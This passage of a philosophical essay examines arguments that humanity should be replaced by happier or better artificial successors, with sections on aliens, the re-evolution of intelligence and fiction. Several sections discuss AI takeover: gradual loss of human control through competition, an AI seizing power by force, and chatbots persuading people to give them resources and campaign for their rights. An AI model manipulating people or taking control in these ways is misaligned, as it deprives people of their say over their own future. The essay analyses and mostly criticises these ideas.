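That makes the fourth step, about what humans would lose, more important than Shiller's brief treatment of it suggests. He says the last humans needn't be lonely or desperate, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. If Danaher is right about artificial offspring, this might be enough. If Scheffler is right that nonhuman persons could console us only somewhat, the last few generations might find their extinction a great loss, even if they lived in comfort.

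Shiller also relies on Lenman, whom he credits with showing that it is not bad in itself for humanity to end sooner rather than later. This fits awkwardly with his claim that the case for replacement grows stronger as the benefits accumulate over many generations. If how long humanity lasts doesn't matter from an impersonal perspective, it is not obvious why how long the successors' utopia lasts should matter.

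### Could we keep our faults, or cure them?

One of three objections Shiller answers is that human imperfections make our lives better, because a life without illness, folly or failure would be shallow. He grants that obstacles can improve a life, and that overcoming one may be worthwhile only if failure is possible. But he argues that nobody feels lucky to be prone to cancer, and that parents don't teach their children to waste money so that they will value solvency more later. It is very unlikely that evolution gave us exactly the amount of misery that is good for us. Engineers designing our successors could choose the amount, and could even give them gambling problems or a tendency to fail at romance if that were best for them.

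This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that our particular faults are ideal, but it is weaker if part of the value of overcoming a fault depends on where the fault came from. For example, a climber might enjoy reaching the summit less if she learned that a committee had given her bad knees to make her enjoy it more.

Another objection is that we could use medicine to improve ourselves instead. Shiller replies that our bodies didn't evolve to be easy to repair, and that genes and environment interact in such complicated ways that fixing one fault may create a worse one. Even humans perfected by medicine would still need a great deal of food, space and property, and we have already turned much of the Earth's surface into farmland. But this need for resources is a much weaker objection to uploading. If people could move into computers and remain themselves, they could give up ageing bodies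 and farmland without making way for anyone else.

The last objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller thinks engineers could use the same resources to create more diversity than humans provide, since humans are all rather alike. Humans have also been destroying natural diversity for centuries, which matters if only that kind counts. It may also be unfair to create people who will be worse off just to make the world more varied. He allows that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities, since a species doesn't need billions of members to survive.

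We can have reasons to keep what already exists besides the diversity it adds. Cohen would want to preserve a cathedral even if the country had fifty others just like it. Once Shiller allows a few small communities of humans, his argument no longer strictly requires our extinction, only that there be far fewer of us.

Shiller is also uncertain about how much besides humanity should be replaced. He replies to those who value natural diversity that machines could live well on part of the Earth's resources and return the rest to nature. But in a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life and give its resources to artificial creatures, because wild animals suffer so much. His principle could also apply to the successors. Once they could build something happier, they would have the same reason to make way for it that we had, and this would continue until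 some successors had the best possible lives.

### How sure would we have to be?

Shiller assumes that the successors would be conscious. He calls the view that we could never know this "very reasonable", but warns that people who rely on it may have to reconsider as we learn more about minds. To see how much the uncertainty matters, suppose the same resources would support either a population of humans with an average well-being of 6 or the same number of successors with an average of 9. Suppose also that the successors are conscious with probability *c*, and that their existence is worth nothing if they aren't.

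Keeping humanity is certain to yield 6, while replacing it yields an expected 9 × *c*, where *c* is the probability that the successors are conscious. Replacement is therefore better in expectation only if *c* is greater than two thirds. Someone who thought the successors were 60% likely to be conscious should reject replacement, even if she expected conscious successors to be 50% happier than we are. On the total view, the threshold falls to one third if the same resources would support twice as many successors.

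The threshold rises if conscious successors might be miserable. At *c* = 80%, replacement has an expected value of 7.2. But if conscious successors have a one-in-twelve chance of a well-being of minus 9, the expected value falls to 6 and the advantage disappears.

So far the example allows only one choice, which we must make at once. In fact we could wait, or divide the resources equally between humans and successors. Suppose again that *c* is 80%, that there is no risk of misery, and that after a century of research we would know whether the successors were conscious:

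| Choice | If they are conscious | If they are not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only humans | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Replace humans now | 9 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Divide the resources equally | 7.5 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Find out first, then choose the better population | 9 | 6 | 8.4 |

The value in the last row applies only after the century of research, during which only humans would exist. Even so, if the figures are values per century, this policy would yield about 838 over a hundred centuries, compared with 720 for immediate replacement. We could later correct the mistake of keeping humans, but nobody would be left to notice if replacing them had been a mistake. The advantage of waiting would disappear if research could never settle the question, but then we would have to risk everything on our first guess.

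Dividing the resources has a lower expected value than immediate replacement, but it can't leave the universe empty of experience and doesn't require anybody to disappear. The averages don't include either advantage. The loss in expected value might also be much smaller than the table implies, because machines that needed neither food nor air could live in deserts or on the Moon, where they would take little from us. A civilisation can have both human and artificial children, unlike Savulescu's parents, who may have to choose one embryo and reject the others.

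Shiller could reply that any field that feeds humans could support more machines instead. On the total view, that is a reason to have fewer humans, however few are left. But most people who find his principle attractive do so because they want future generations to have good lives, and they can want that without wanting every field used to produce as much happiness as possible.

### Nice machines and worthy ones

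Ten years before Shiller, the philosopher Eric Dietrich reached a similar conclusion in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), but based it on how badly we behave rather than how unhappy we are. He says humans are to other species what an asteroid was to the dinosaurs, and cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species could be extinct within a century. He says we are also terrible to each other, and that education can't cure us because some of our worst behaviour evolved. For example, he says that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed, and compares this to langur monkeys, among which a new dominant male kills the infants his predecessor fathered.

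Dietrich proposes preserving what is best in us, especially art and science, by building machines that share it but lack our vices. The machines would follow our best moral theories, and once they were ready, he thinks we should "exit, stage left". He expects this to leave a planet of "nice machines" that would be imperfect but behave far better than we do.

The evolutionary argument is weaker than Dietrich supposes. Most stepfathers never harm a child, and murder is many times more common in some societies than in others, although people everywhere share the same evolutionary past. So people can largely restrain inherited tendencies. His point about other species is stronger, but it supports leaving them more room, which we could do without dying out.

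Dietrich also raises an interesting objection to his own view. To keep the machines free of prejudice, we would give them a purely scientific view of the world. They would never have believed that thunder was Thor's hammer, and they would have received our physics without struggling for it. With no sense of mystery, they might never feel wonder, and so might be morally good but make no art or profound science. Dietrich replies that they would still have the problems of philosophy. They would be conscious and unable to explain why, and like us they would argue about whether morality depends on consequences or on the acts themselves. Some would eventually wonder why these problems were so hard. This reply is plausible, but it better explains how the machines could become philosophers than how they could become composers.

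Other advocates focus more on why we can't stop the successors than on why they would be better. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres quotes Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we should not resist it even though it may displace us from existence. Moravec wrote in 1989 that he cheerfully expected the human race to be in its last century, and suggested how to help the process along. Google co-founder Larry Page has called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

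Inevitability is a poor reason to welcome anything. Death is inevitable, but we don't conclude that we should die sooner or that doctors are wasting their time. And if succession were inevitable, nobody would need to help it along.

Faggella's two main criteria for a worthy successor are that it is conscious and that it keeps developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He calls the totality of such powers "potentia" and thinks humans have achieved only a tiny part of what is possible.

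Faggella's consciousness requirement excludes Bostrom's empty park, but his growth requirement is harder to defend because it matters what a being grows into. A conscious tyrant that kept devising new pleasures for itself and new torments for its subjects would meet both requirements. If Faggella replied that devising torments is the wrong kind of growth, he would need a further standard to identify the right kind, and that standard would probably include ordinary kindness.

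### Is replacement just extinction?

David A. Price called technologists of this kind "cheerful apocalyptics" in a *Wall Street Journal* essay, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism to stop them from winning. In Truthdig, Torres classifies them as pro-extinctionists, alongside pessimists who think life contains too much suffering and radical environmentalists who want to save the rest of nature from us. Torres considers the technologists the most dangerous of the three groups, partly because most pessimists and environmentalists insist that our extinction be voluntary, while the technologists' view is compatible with a violent takeover.

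This is a fair warning about anyone who says that we shouldn't resist. It is unfair to Shiller, whom Torres also cites, because Shiller explicitly rules out force. The classification also groups pessimists like Benatar, who would like there to be no conscious life at all, with Dietrich, who wants a planet full of it. In terms Torres introduced elsewhere, Dietrich favours terminal extinction but opposes final extinction. In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two books critical of such ideas, Ćirković (2026) objects to treating transhumanism and antihumanism as symmetrical.

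But Torres is right that people who lose sight of this distinction may misunderstand who is on their side. Elon Musk has described himself as a humanist fighting "extinctionists", and disagrees with Page about whether to let AI take over. Torres replies that Musk's company Neuralink aims to merge human brains with AI, so Musk is worried only about what will replace us, not about being replaced. For Torres, a real humanist opposes letting any posthuman replace or marginalise our species within the next few centuries or millennia. This definition leaves open what a humanist should think about a replacement in the year 50,000, and Torres accepts that our species will disappear in the very long run. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how soon replacement should happen and who should decide.

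### Why might people believe it?

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit focuses more on why successionism might spread than on whether it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could destroy us, and they want to believe they are good people. They may also be sad at the thought that machines will make them obsolete, and used to thinking that technology improves life. Kulveit expects ideas that relieve this tension to spread, whether or not they are true. If our replacement by machines would be a noble step in the history of the universe, then the people who build the machines are heroes, the future will be good, and there is nothing to be sad about.

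Kulveit thinks successionists can build this story on what is already familiar to people, including disgust at human cruelty, the moral success of campaigns against racism, the thought that machines are our children, and theories that history has a direction. A person who learned at school to admire those who fought for equality may be troubled by the charge that defending humanity is bigotry against machines.

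Successionism could still be correct even if all this is true, because why people believe something doesn't determine whether it is true. One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit agreed that more than one example would have been better, and said he had similar concerns about the spread of ideas of doom. The analysis does give us a reason to be careful when an argument for our own replacement flatters the person making it.

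In an appendix, Kulveit does answer the successionists. His best point is that they often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might be desirable at some time, then rely on the much bolder claim that the kinds likely to happen if we do nothing will be good. Shiller argues only for the modest claim, so his paper doesn't justify handing the world to whatever a company happens to build next.

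Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* shows how much the two claims differ. It partly supports Shiller's assumption that machines could lack our vices, by arguing that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can choose training data that doesn't and can monitor what an AI does and thinks. But it adds that an AI that had seized power would probably be less moral than average, because the seizure would suggest that its developers' methods had failed. An AI that replaced us by force would therefore be less likely than most to be the kind of successor Shiller describes.

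Kulveit also thinks that individual humans, and humanity as a whole, could become much wiser, and that a wiser humanity would be better placed to decide whether to hand over. Like the century of research in the example above, this is a reason to postpone the decision rather than to rule out replacement forever. Machines are improving much faster than we are, and an impatient successionist could object to waiting on those grounds, but their rate of improvement is no evidence of whether they would be worth making way for.

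Each of these critics has a premise of Shiller's to reject, and Shiller has something to say in reply:

| Critic | Premise to reject | What Shiller could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | A comfortable extinction would cost us little, because only our well-being is at stake | Even Cohen's bias in favour of existing things can give way to a large enough improvement |
| Panickssery | We should want the best lives for future generations, whoever they are | Attachment to one's own kind has often led people to favour their own race or sex |
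| Yudkowsky | We could easily leave out our vices and keep everything of value | Then the time for replacement has not come, and may never come |
| Torres | What is valuable in us can exist in other beings | It is hard to name anything we couldn't replicate except our natural origin, which has no special importance |
| Kulveit | We could know that the successors' lives would be better | We should find out before we act, and act if the answer is yes |

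Shiller's reply to Panickssery is the least convincing of these. He can't discredit every attachment by listing bad ones such as racism, since people are also attached to their own children. His reply about natural origins would satisfy someone who valued us only for our qualities, but not Cohen, who could concede that engineers might reproduce all our qualities and still say they had made something else.

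### Does well-behaved AI lead to the same place?

People who work on AI alignment usually hope to prevent a takeover, but their success might lead to one. Suppose we build machines that share our values and have better judgement than we do. The argument goes that, by our own values, we should then want the machines to make the decisions. If they are wiser than us about medicine, law, war and eventually what makes life worth living, it becomes hard to say which decisions we should keep for ourselves.

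*The Silent Consensus*, a 2026 lecture by an OpenAI employee, describes how competition could lead to the same result. It begins with a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than any human can, even with AI's help. Since people only slow such a company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, and then in government, humans live comfortably but are no longer in charge, even though no machine has rebelled and no owner wanted this outcome.

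The lecturer finds this outcome detestable, but thinks that many people in the industry quietly assume it is unavoidable. One objection is that nobody controls the world even now. He replies that humans together still have more power over it than any other species. He bases our claim to keep that power on our past, not our intelligence. We came up out of the mud, discovered ethics and law, and built a civilisation that belongs to us. He argues that we should keep our standing when a more intelligent machine arrives, just as a citizen keeps hers when her neighbour has better judgement.

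The comparison with the neighbour is persuasive, but it doesn't establish that humans should stay in charge. A clever neighbour can't take away my vote, but he has one too. If the machines were persons, the same principle might give them votes, and they might soon outnumber us. The case for human control would therefore also depend on the appeal to the past, but the lecturer himself grants that machines that have read nearly everything we wrote are heirs to that past "in some sense".

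A better reply to the argument from wisdom is that most of us want to run our own lives even when someone else could run them better. A mother may know whom her grown son ought to marry and still do wrong by arranging it. Machines that shared our values would share this one, so they would give advice and leave many decisions to us. But this reply doesn't help with competition, which depends on what the machines' owners want rather than on what the machines value. Owners could agree to keep humans in charge, or governments could require them to, but each company and country would be tempted to break the agreement.

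Humanity could lose control to AI without dying out. Shiller's last humans leave no descendants, whereas people who had only lost control could go on having children for a million years. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes an Axios report that many people inside the AI company Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei, the company's chief executive, denied believing that we should surrender human free will, and said that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Someone could consistently want to hand over some decisions and still be horrified by Shiller's proposal, though people who had lost control could do little if the AI changed its mind about them.

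### Would everyone agree to it?

Since Shiller excludes force, his proposal depends on what people would accept. Few participants in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues called human extinction good, but the question didn't mention successors. Truthdig cites another survey in which 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. People who fear that threat might still accept a peaceful succession by machines they had come to love, so neither result shows whether people would support Shiller's proposal.

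Majority approval wouldn't be enough for humanity to die out by choice in any case. Suppose that 99% of people were persuaded and had no children. The remaining 1% would be 80 million people. If they had four children per couple, and their descendants did the same, there would be more than ten billion humans after seven generations, or about two centuries. Everyone would have to make the same choice, generation after generation, including the descendants of those who refused.

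Kulveit says that the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. Shiller proposes what looks like a third way, gradual decline, but if nobody coerces or deceives the people who refuse, it will probably lead to humans and successors living side by side. Judging by the arithmetic, Kulveit therefore seems nearly right about complete extinction.

Trickery may be the more serious worry. Kulveit observes that some chatbots have already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for their rights, though the chatbots have not obviously made any progress in moral philosophy. More capable machines might persuade nearly everyone that humanity should end. This would look much like the free agreement that Shiller requires, and even the people who agreed might be unable to tell the difference.

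## Would aliens or a later species on Earth make up for our absence?

Humanity could disappear without leaving a successor of its own, and other intelligent beings might still appear. If the descendants of baboons, or aliens from another galaxy, later did much of what we would have done, our extinction would be a smaller loss than it seems. Let *r* be the probability that another intelligent species would take our place, and let *v* be the value of what it would achieve in our place, as a fraction of what we would have achieved. The loss is then (1 − *r* × *v*) times as large as it seems. If *r* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.8, 60% of the loss remains.

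The formula applies only to the further loss, not to the deaths of the people now alive. If the newcomers would do more harm than good, *v* is negative and the further loss grows. If *r* is 0.5 and *v* is −0.4, that loss is 120% of what it would be with no newcomers.

In *Futures Sustainability*, Tonn (2007) made a similar comparison. On his account, we should favour our own extinction only if a new species' chance of evolving, multiplied by its chance of then surviving, is greater than our own chance of surviving. Suppose we have a 30% chance of surviving, and a new species has a 50% chance of evolving and then a 40% chance of surviving. Its combined chance is 20%, so we have the better chance, as Tonn thinks we do. But the loss from our extinction would then be only a third as great as it would be if no species could follow us.

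On the total view, aliens reduce the loss from our extinction only if they do something because we are gone, such as settling stars that we would have used. This means *r* is not the probability that aliens exist. If two civilisations are too far apart ever to reach each other and one dies out, the other has no more planets, people or happiness than it would have had anyway, so its existence does not reduce the loss. A later species on Earth would be more likely to reduce the loss, since it would probably never get the chance to develop while we were here.

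### Could intelligence evolve again on Earth?

There seems to be plenty of time for another intelligent species to evolve on Earth. As the Sun brightens, the weathering of rocks may draw carbon dioxide out of the air until plants starve, and an influential estimate from 1992 gave them about 900 million years. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) argues that land plants will probably last until the heat kills them, in 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a three-dimensional climate model and finds a similar limit of about 1.8 billion years. Large animals would presumably die sooner, because most land plants can survive until the average temperature reaches about 50°C. In an interview with Big Think, Ord gives complex life about 500 million years. That is still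 more than seven times as long as the time since the dinosaurs died out, and our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees less than ten million years ago.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks evolution would probably produce another self-conscious species in this time. Eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times, and crows, dolphins and octopuses all solve problems. Big Think adds that a flightless bird on the atoll of Aldabra died out when the sea covered the island and evolved again after the water fell. But it could evolve again because the flying birds it came from were still living on Madagascar and only had to lose an ability, whereas our parent species is gone. Scientific American's *Who Might Replace Us?* reports that the writer Alan Weisman's candidate is the baboon, which adapted to the savanna as our ancestors did but would have to evolve much further.

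The main reason for doubt is an argument by the physicist Brandon Carter, which *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) explains and criticises. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence, since the pace of evolution has nothing to do with the lifetime of stars. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so most planets never produce it and those that do tend to produce it late. He attributed this to one or two "hard steps" in evolution, each of which takes so long on average that most planets run out of time.

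After our extinction, evolution wouldn't have to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells. It would have to repeat only the steps that surviving animals had not yet taken. A plague that killed only humans would leave apes and monkeys, whereas an asteroid might leave nothing on land bigger than a rat, and a machine that consumed the whole planet would leave nothing at all. Suppose that apes survive and need just one more step, which has the same small chance of happening in any given year. The probability that it happens in time depends on how long it takes on average:

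| Average time for the step | If 1 billion years remain | If 1.8 billion years remain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 billion years | 63% | 83% |
| 10 billion years | 10% | 16% |
| 100 billion years | 1% | 2% |

The new climate models matter much less than whether the last step is hard. Carter thought it was, but Mills and colleagues doubt that any of the steps were hard. Complex life may have appeared late because the Earth's surface was unfit for it until then. An event that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out. Or the first species to take a step may have kept others from taking it. Human-like intelligence could have evolved more than once among our relatives before our ancestors drove the others to extinction. If so, our disappearance would remove what mainly keeps it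 from evolving again.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. Ord calls the chance of re-evolution "much smaller" than people imagine. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill also warns against relying on it, because the apparent emptiness of the universe suggests that some step towards a technological species is extremely improbable, and that step could be a late one. There is no good reason to treat the four rows of the table as equally likely, but doing so would put *r* between 40% and 50%.

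### Would aliens take our place?

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) think that aliens will eventually fill most of the universe. They start by asking why we appeared so early. If intelligence requires several hard steps, the chance of completing them rises steeply with time, and many small stars will shine for trillions of years. By their calculation, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They suggest that we are early because some civilisations spread in every direction and leave no room for new ones, so a species like ours has to appear before they arrive.

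They call such civilisations "grabby". In the model, these all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and last until another one displaces them. Three numbers then determine the pattern:

- **The number of hard steps:** the history of life on Earth suggests between 3 and 12, with 6 as a cautious middle estimate.
- **How often grabby civilisations arise:** the model treats today as a typical date for one to begin, since our own descendants might become one.
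- **How fast they expand:** slow expanders would take up large parts of our sky, and we see none. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers ever see them coming. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the evidence badly.

On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we would meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

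If that is right, *r* is close to 1 for anyone whose hopes for humanity depend on settling space, because neighbouring aliens would settle the galaxies we left empty. They would start perhaps a billion years later than we would have, but the smallest stars may last 20,000 billion years, so the delay would make almost no difference. The aliens would, however, be far too late to replace Sagan's 500 trillion people, all of whom would have lived within the next ten million years.

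Much depends on hard steps, which Mills and colleagues doubt ever existed. Hanson and colleagues estimate their number partly from how much time the Earth has left. With 1.1 billion years remaining out of 5.4 billion, the formula they use gives about four steps. If 1.86 billion years remain, as Graham and colleagues think possible, it gives only a little over two, though how quickly life first appeared still suggests many more. For anyone estimating *r*, hard steps are a reason to expect aliens to fill the universe, but if the last step was hard, they are also a reason not to expect a second intelligent species on Earth.

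The emptiness of the sky is open to interpretation too. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread through space without producing anything we could easily see. Hanson and colleagues allow that the changes could be this subtle, and say their estimate of expansion speed would then not hold.

### How good would their values be?

Whoever takes our place might use it much better or much worse than we would. We have studied only one technological species, our own, so every estimate of *v* generalises from a single case.

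A technological species has to teach its young, divide up its work and keep agreements for generations. Human morality grew partly out of such practices, so there is some reason to hope that such a species would develop a morality too. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers can discover, aliens could discover them as well. But cooperating within a group doesn't guarantee concern for outsiders, since ants that cooperate closely within a nest also slaughter neighboring colonies.

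The aliens who reached our part of space might also be worse than typical aliens. Hanson and colleagues expect competition to favour whoever expands fastest, and the fastest settlers may not be the kindest. If the settlers were unconscious machines, the result could be a galaxy-sized version of Bostrom's "Disneyland without children", with a *v* of zero.

On the other hand, we have no evidence that humans are better than the average intelligent species, and our treatment of chickens suggests that we could easily be worse. Any civilisation that has lasted for millions of years has managed not to destroy itself, perhaps because its members are patient and fair, though it might instead be a very efficient tyranny.

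The answer depends partly on the standard we apply. If happiness is all that matters, aliens could do as well as we could. If Yudkowsky is right that a good future needs most of the values humans happened to evolve, we have a large advantage over them. If, like Cohen, we cherish this particular humanity, no alien achievement can replace it, and the formula applies only to whatever else we value.

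Estimating *r* and *v* separately is also risky. Suppose there is an even chance that aliens are ruthless settlers, who would certainly take our place but achieve only 20% of what we would have, or gentle aliens, who would achieve as much as we would have but will never come. The average *r* is 0.5 and the average *v* is 0.6, so using these averages in the formula suggests that 70% of the loss remains. In fact 90% remains, because only the ruthless aliens would take our place, and they would achieve much less than the average *v* implies.

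On the total view, our absence would still be a great loss even on generous guesses about *r* and *v*. Both would have to be about 0.995 to remove 99% of the loss. If the full loss is Sagan's 500 trillion lives, the remaining 1% is five trillion lives. A high *r* matters more when we choose between ways of improving the future, because if somebody will fill our place anyway, it becomes less important merely to have a future and more important to make ours better than theirs would be.

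### Does it matter more if we are alone?

Aliens might make our extinction less important even if they never took our place. Kahane (2016) claims in *Anybody Out There?* that, apart from how much it matters to us, the importance of our extinction depends almost entirely on whether we are alone in the universe. Our extinction would be sad but minor if intelligent life is everywhere, but it could end everything that has value if there is none elsewhere.

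Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, bases this on a distinction between value and significance. Agony is equally bad in a closet and in a vast empty hall. But a thing's significance is how much attention it deserves, which depends on what else there is to attend to. A tragic accident that fills pages of the *Didcot Gazette* may get only a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire. Kahane therefore argues that the size of the universe can't make us insignificant, because nearly all of it is empty, but that many other civilisations could. He adds that being the only civilisation would also increase our value, as rarity does for an antique statue.

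Williams would object that the cosmos has no point of view from which anything could be significant. Kahane replies that taking a cosmic standpoint just means taking everything into account. People who think all value comes from human concerns can do this too, just as they can find the stars beautiful.

Ord makes a related argument in *The Precipice*. Humans are the only moral agents we know of. If there will never be any others, then once we are gone, nothing in the universe will ever again be done because someone saw that it was right. Unlike the total view, this argument makes the existence of distant aliens directly relevant, since moral agency could continue with them even if they never came near us.

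Whether Kahane is right about a crowded universe depends on how alike its civilisations are. Readers lose almost nothing when a library loses one of its hundred copies of a book, but if it loses its only copy, they lose that book, however good the others are. Civilisations that evolved around different stars would surely be more like different books than copies of one. Our end might then deserve a smaller share of an impartial observer's attention, but no less would be lost than if we were alone.

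A reader of Kahane's essay objected that nobody could ever search the whole universe to establish that we are alone. That is probably true, but we don't need to be certain. If there is a one in three chance that we are alone, there is the same chance that destroying ourselves would end all thought everywhere. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) describes the physicist Max Tegmark's argument that we are probably alone. Nobody knows the chance of intelligence arising on a given planet even to the nearest power of ten, so Tegmark treats every power of ten as equally likely. Most of these chances are so small that we should expect no neighbours within sight. This conclusion reflects our ignorance more than any evidence that we are alone.

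Kahane's conclusion supports preserving successors of any kind. He says that if we are alone, it matters enormously that beings like us exist, but not especially that they be human.

### Should we seed other worlds?

Someone who fears that we are alone might want to start new lineages elsewhere. The chemist Michael Mautner proposes directed panspermia, which means sending microbes to young planetary systems, where they could evolve for billions of years. Centauri Dreams' *Directed Panspermia* (2010) quotes him saying that we have "a moral obligation to plan for the propagation of life", and that doing so could give human existence a cosmic purpose.

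In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, Sivula (2022) concludes that seeding other worlds with life might be extremely good or extremely bad, depending on which theory of value in environmental ethics is correct and how common life already is. Even people who value all living things hold different theories of value. In *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Koberlein contrasts the view that more life is always better, which seems to make seeding a duty, with the view that variety is what matters, which might permit seeding only as a last resort to save life from Earth.

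For anyone who mainly values intelligent life, seeding planets with microbes is a very poor strategy. If one seeded world in a thousand eventually had animals, and one in a thousand of those produced an intelligent species, a million seeded worlds would yield a thousand worlds with animals but only one civilisation. If most wild animals have bad lives, we would have created misery on a thousand planets for hundreds of millions of years, with nobody there to relieve it and no way to recall the microbes. Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, weighs the possibility of enormous happiness against that of astronomical suffering. The happiness would depend on a long series of lucky steps, while the suffering would need only animals that can feel pain.

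Seeding could also destroy existing life. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* treats protecting that life as paramount. Checking for life first would help, but could miss native microbes deep under the ice. Seeding even a lifeless world might do harm. Mills and colleagues discuss the possibility that the first life on Earth prevented life from starting here a second time. Microbes from Earth could do the same elsewhere, leaving a copy of our lineage where a unique one might have arisen. We may soon be able to look for life on distant planets, which is a strong reason to wait unless life on Earth is about to end.

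### Strangers who will never meet us

Rescuing an alien civilisation is easier to justify than creating one. Suppose astronomers find an intelligent species 500 light years away that has not yet invented the telescope. In 3,000 years, an asteroid will kill them all. For 1% of the world's income over ten years, we could send a probe that would arrive in time to deflect the asteroid. The aliens would never hear of us, and nobody now alive would learn whether the plan had worked.

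Most of Scheffler's reasons for caring about later generations don't apply here, because the aliens won't continue our projects and have nothing to offer us. But we can also justify helping them without the total view. The probe wouldn't affect their lives until it arrived, so the same individuals would be living on the planet in 3,000 years whether or not we sent it. Without it they would die, which would be worse for them. Narveson could therefore support the rescue, since it would save people rather than make new ones. A contractualist could say that each of them could reasonably reject a principle that allowed us to ignore them when helping would burden us so little.

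Partiality toward humans is a weaker excuse here than it was for the captain who could reach only one of two sinking ships, because we could help the aliens without letting any human die. We might be entitled to put human patients first if the money came from hospitals, but it is hard to see how we could justify refusing if it came from cosmetics and fireworks. We couldn't be sure that the aliens would use their future well, but nobody asks for that assurance before pulling a stranger's child out of a river.

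In a variant of the case, no asteroid is coming. The aliens have become infertile, and the last of them will die peacefully in old age. They are not unhappy about this but would be glad of a cure, which our probe could deliver for the same price. The main reason to send it would be to continue a line of intelligent beings. Many people who would pay to stop the asteroid would hesitate to pay for the cure. Someone who would pay nothing for it, but a great deal to spare humanity the same peaceful end, probably cares more about humanity than about intelligent life as such.

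## How does fiction portray benevolent successors?

Philosophers usually describe a successor in a sentence or two and give it whatever traits the argument needs. Novelists, playwrights and film-makers have to supply more detail, such as how the successors came about, what happened to the humans, and who survives to tell the story. Many fictional successors are kind, but some of the kind ones never ask humans what they want.

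### Descendants who carry on the line

In *Last and First Men* (1930), the British writer Olaf Stapledon follows eighteen human species over about two billion years, beginning with ours. Some later species evolve, while earlier humans design others, such as the small flying people whom the bird-worshipping Sixth Men create on Venus. The narrator belongs to the eighteenth species, the Last Men of Neptune, who can enter the minds of people in the past. He says he is dictating the book to a twentieth-century author who thinks he is making it up.

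The Last Men are unusually fond of us for a successor species. They are trying to get to know every past human mind they can enter, including the worst, as an act of "filial piety". Even so, the narrator calls our species only "superficially human".

Humans treat other beings less well. When the Moon is about to fall on the Earth, the Fifth Men need a new home and choose Venus, where swordfish-shaped creatures already have cities under the sea. The humans reason that they are the higher type, as far as anyone can judge, and that the natives will eventually run out of the radioactive matter they live on. They admit that the natives might be superior in ways humans can't notice, but reply that the same could be true of jellyfish. The oxygen the settlers release is slowly burning the natives up, so the settlers use a fleet of submarines to kill the rest and end their misery. Some of the Fifth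 Men despair over this, while others come to think it was "terrible, but right".

A reader who has followed humanity through five species may agree, though she would probably feel differently if a Venerian had written the chapter. Being human doesn't guarantee safety either. One branch of the settlers' descendants evolves into seal-like hunters, and a more human branch harpoons them all because it resents how well they fish.

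Much later, astronomers discover that a diseased star will infect the Sun and make life on Neptune impossible within about thirty thousand years. The Last Men stop having children and begin making tiny particles that the Sun's radiation can carry to other stars. A few of these might grow into simple organisms with a built-in tendency to evolve intelligence and other essentials of human nature. That tendency makes this a better plan than Mautner's for anyone who mainly values intelligent life. But the narrator never mentions checking whether the new planets already have inhabitants, which is surprising in someone who still pities the Venerians.

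It is hard to say why the Last Men bother. They believe that whatever has existed is permanently part of the world, so they don't think their lives need successors to have been worthwhile. They would much rather spend their remaining time on art and the study of the past. After the radiation damages their brains and makes them selfish and quarrelsome, the narrator finds "no rational defence" of the work, unless it is rational to carry out a plan they made when they were wiser.

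That defence is better than he thinks, since a man who has promised himself he will stay sober has good reason to trust his earlier judgement when he wants a drink. But it doesn't explain why the wiser Last Men wanted to sow the seeds in the first place. They had hoped that some mind would one day know and admire the whole universe, and that humanity might help bring this about. Such a mind needn't be human, and Stapledon doesn't suggest that it would be.

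### Heirs who remember us

In Clifford Simak's *City* (1952), dogs inherit the Earth. A man named Webster surgically alters them so they can speak, and robots serve as their hands. The book consists of eight legends that dogs have passed down for thousands of years, each with an introduction in which canine scholars debate its meaning. According to Reactor's *Gone to the Dogs*, these scholars treat the human race as mythical.

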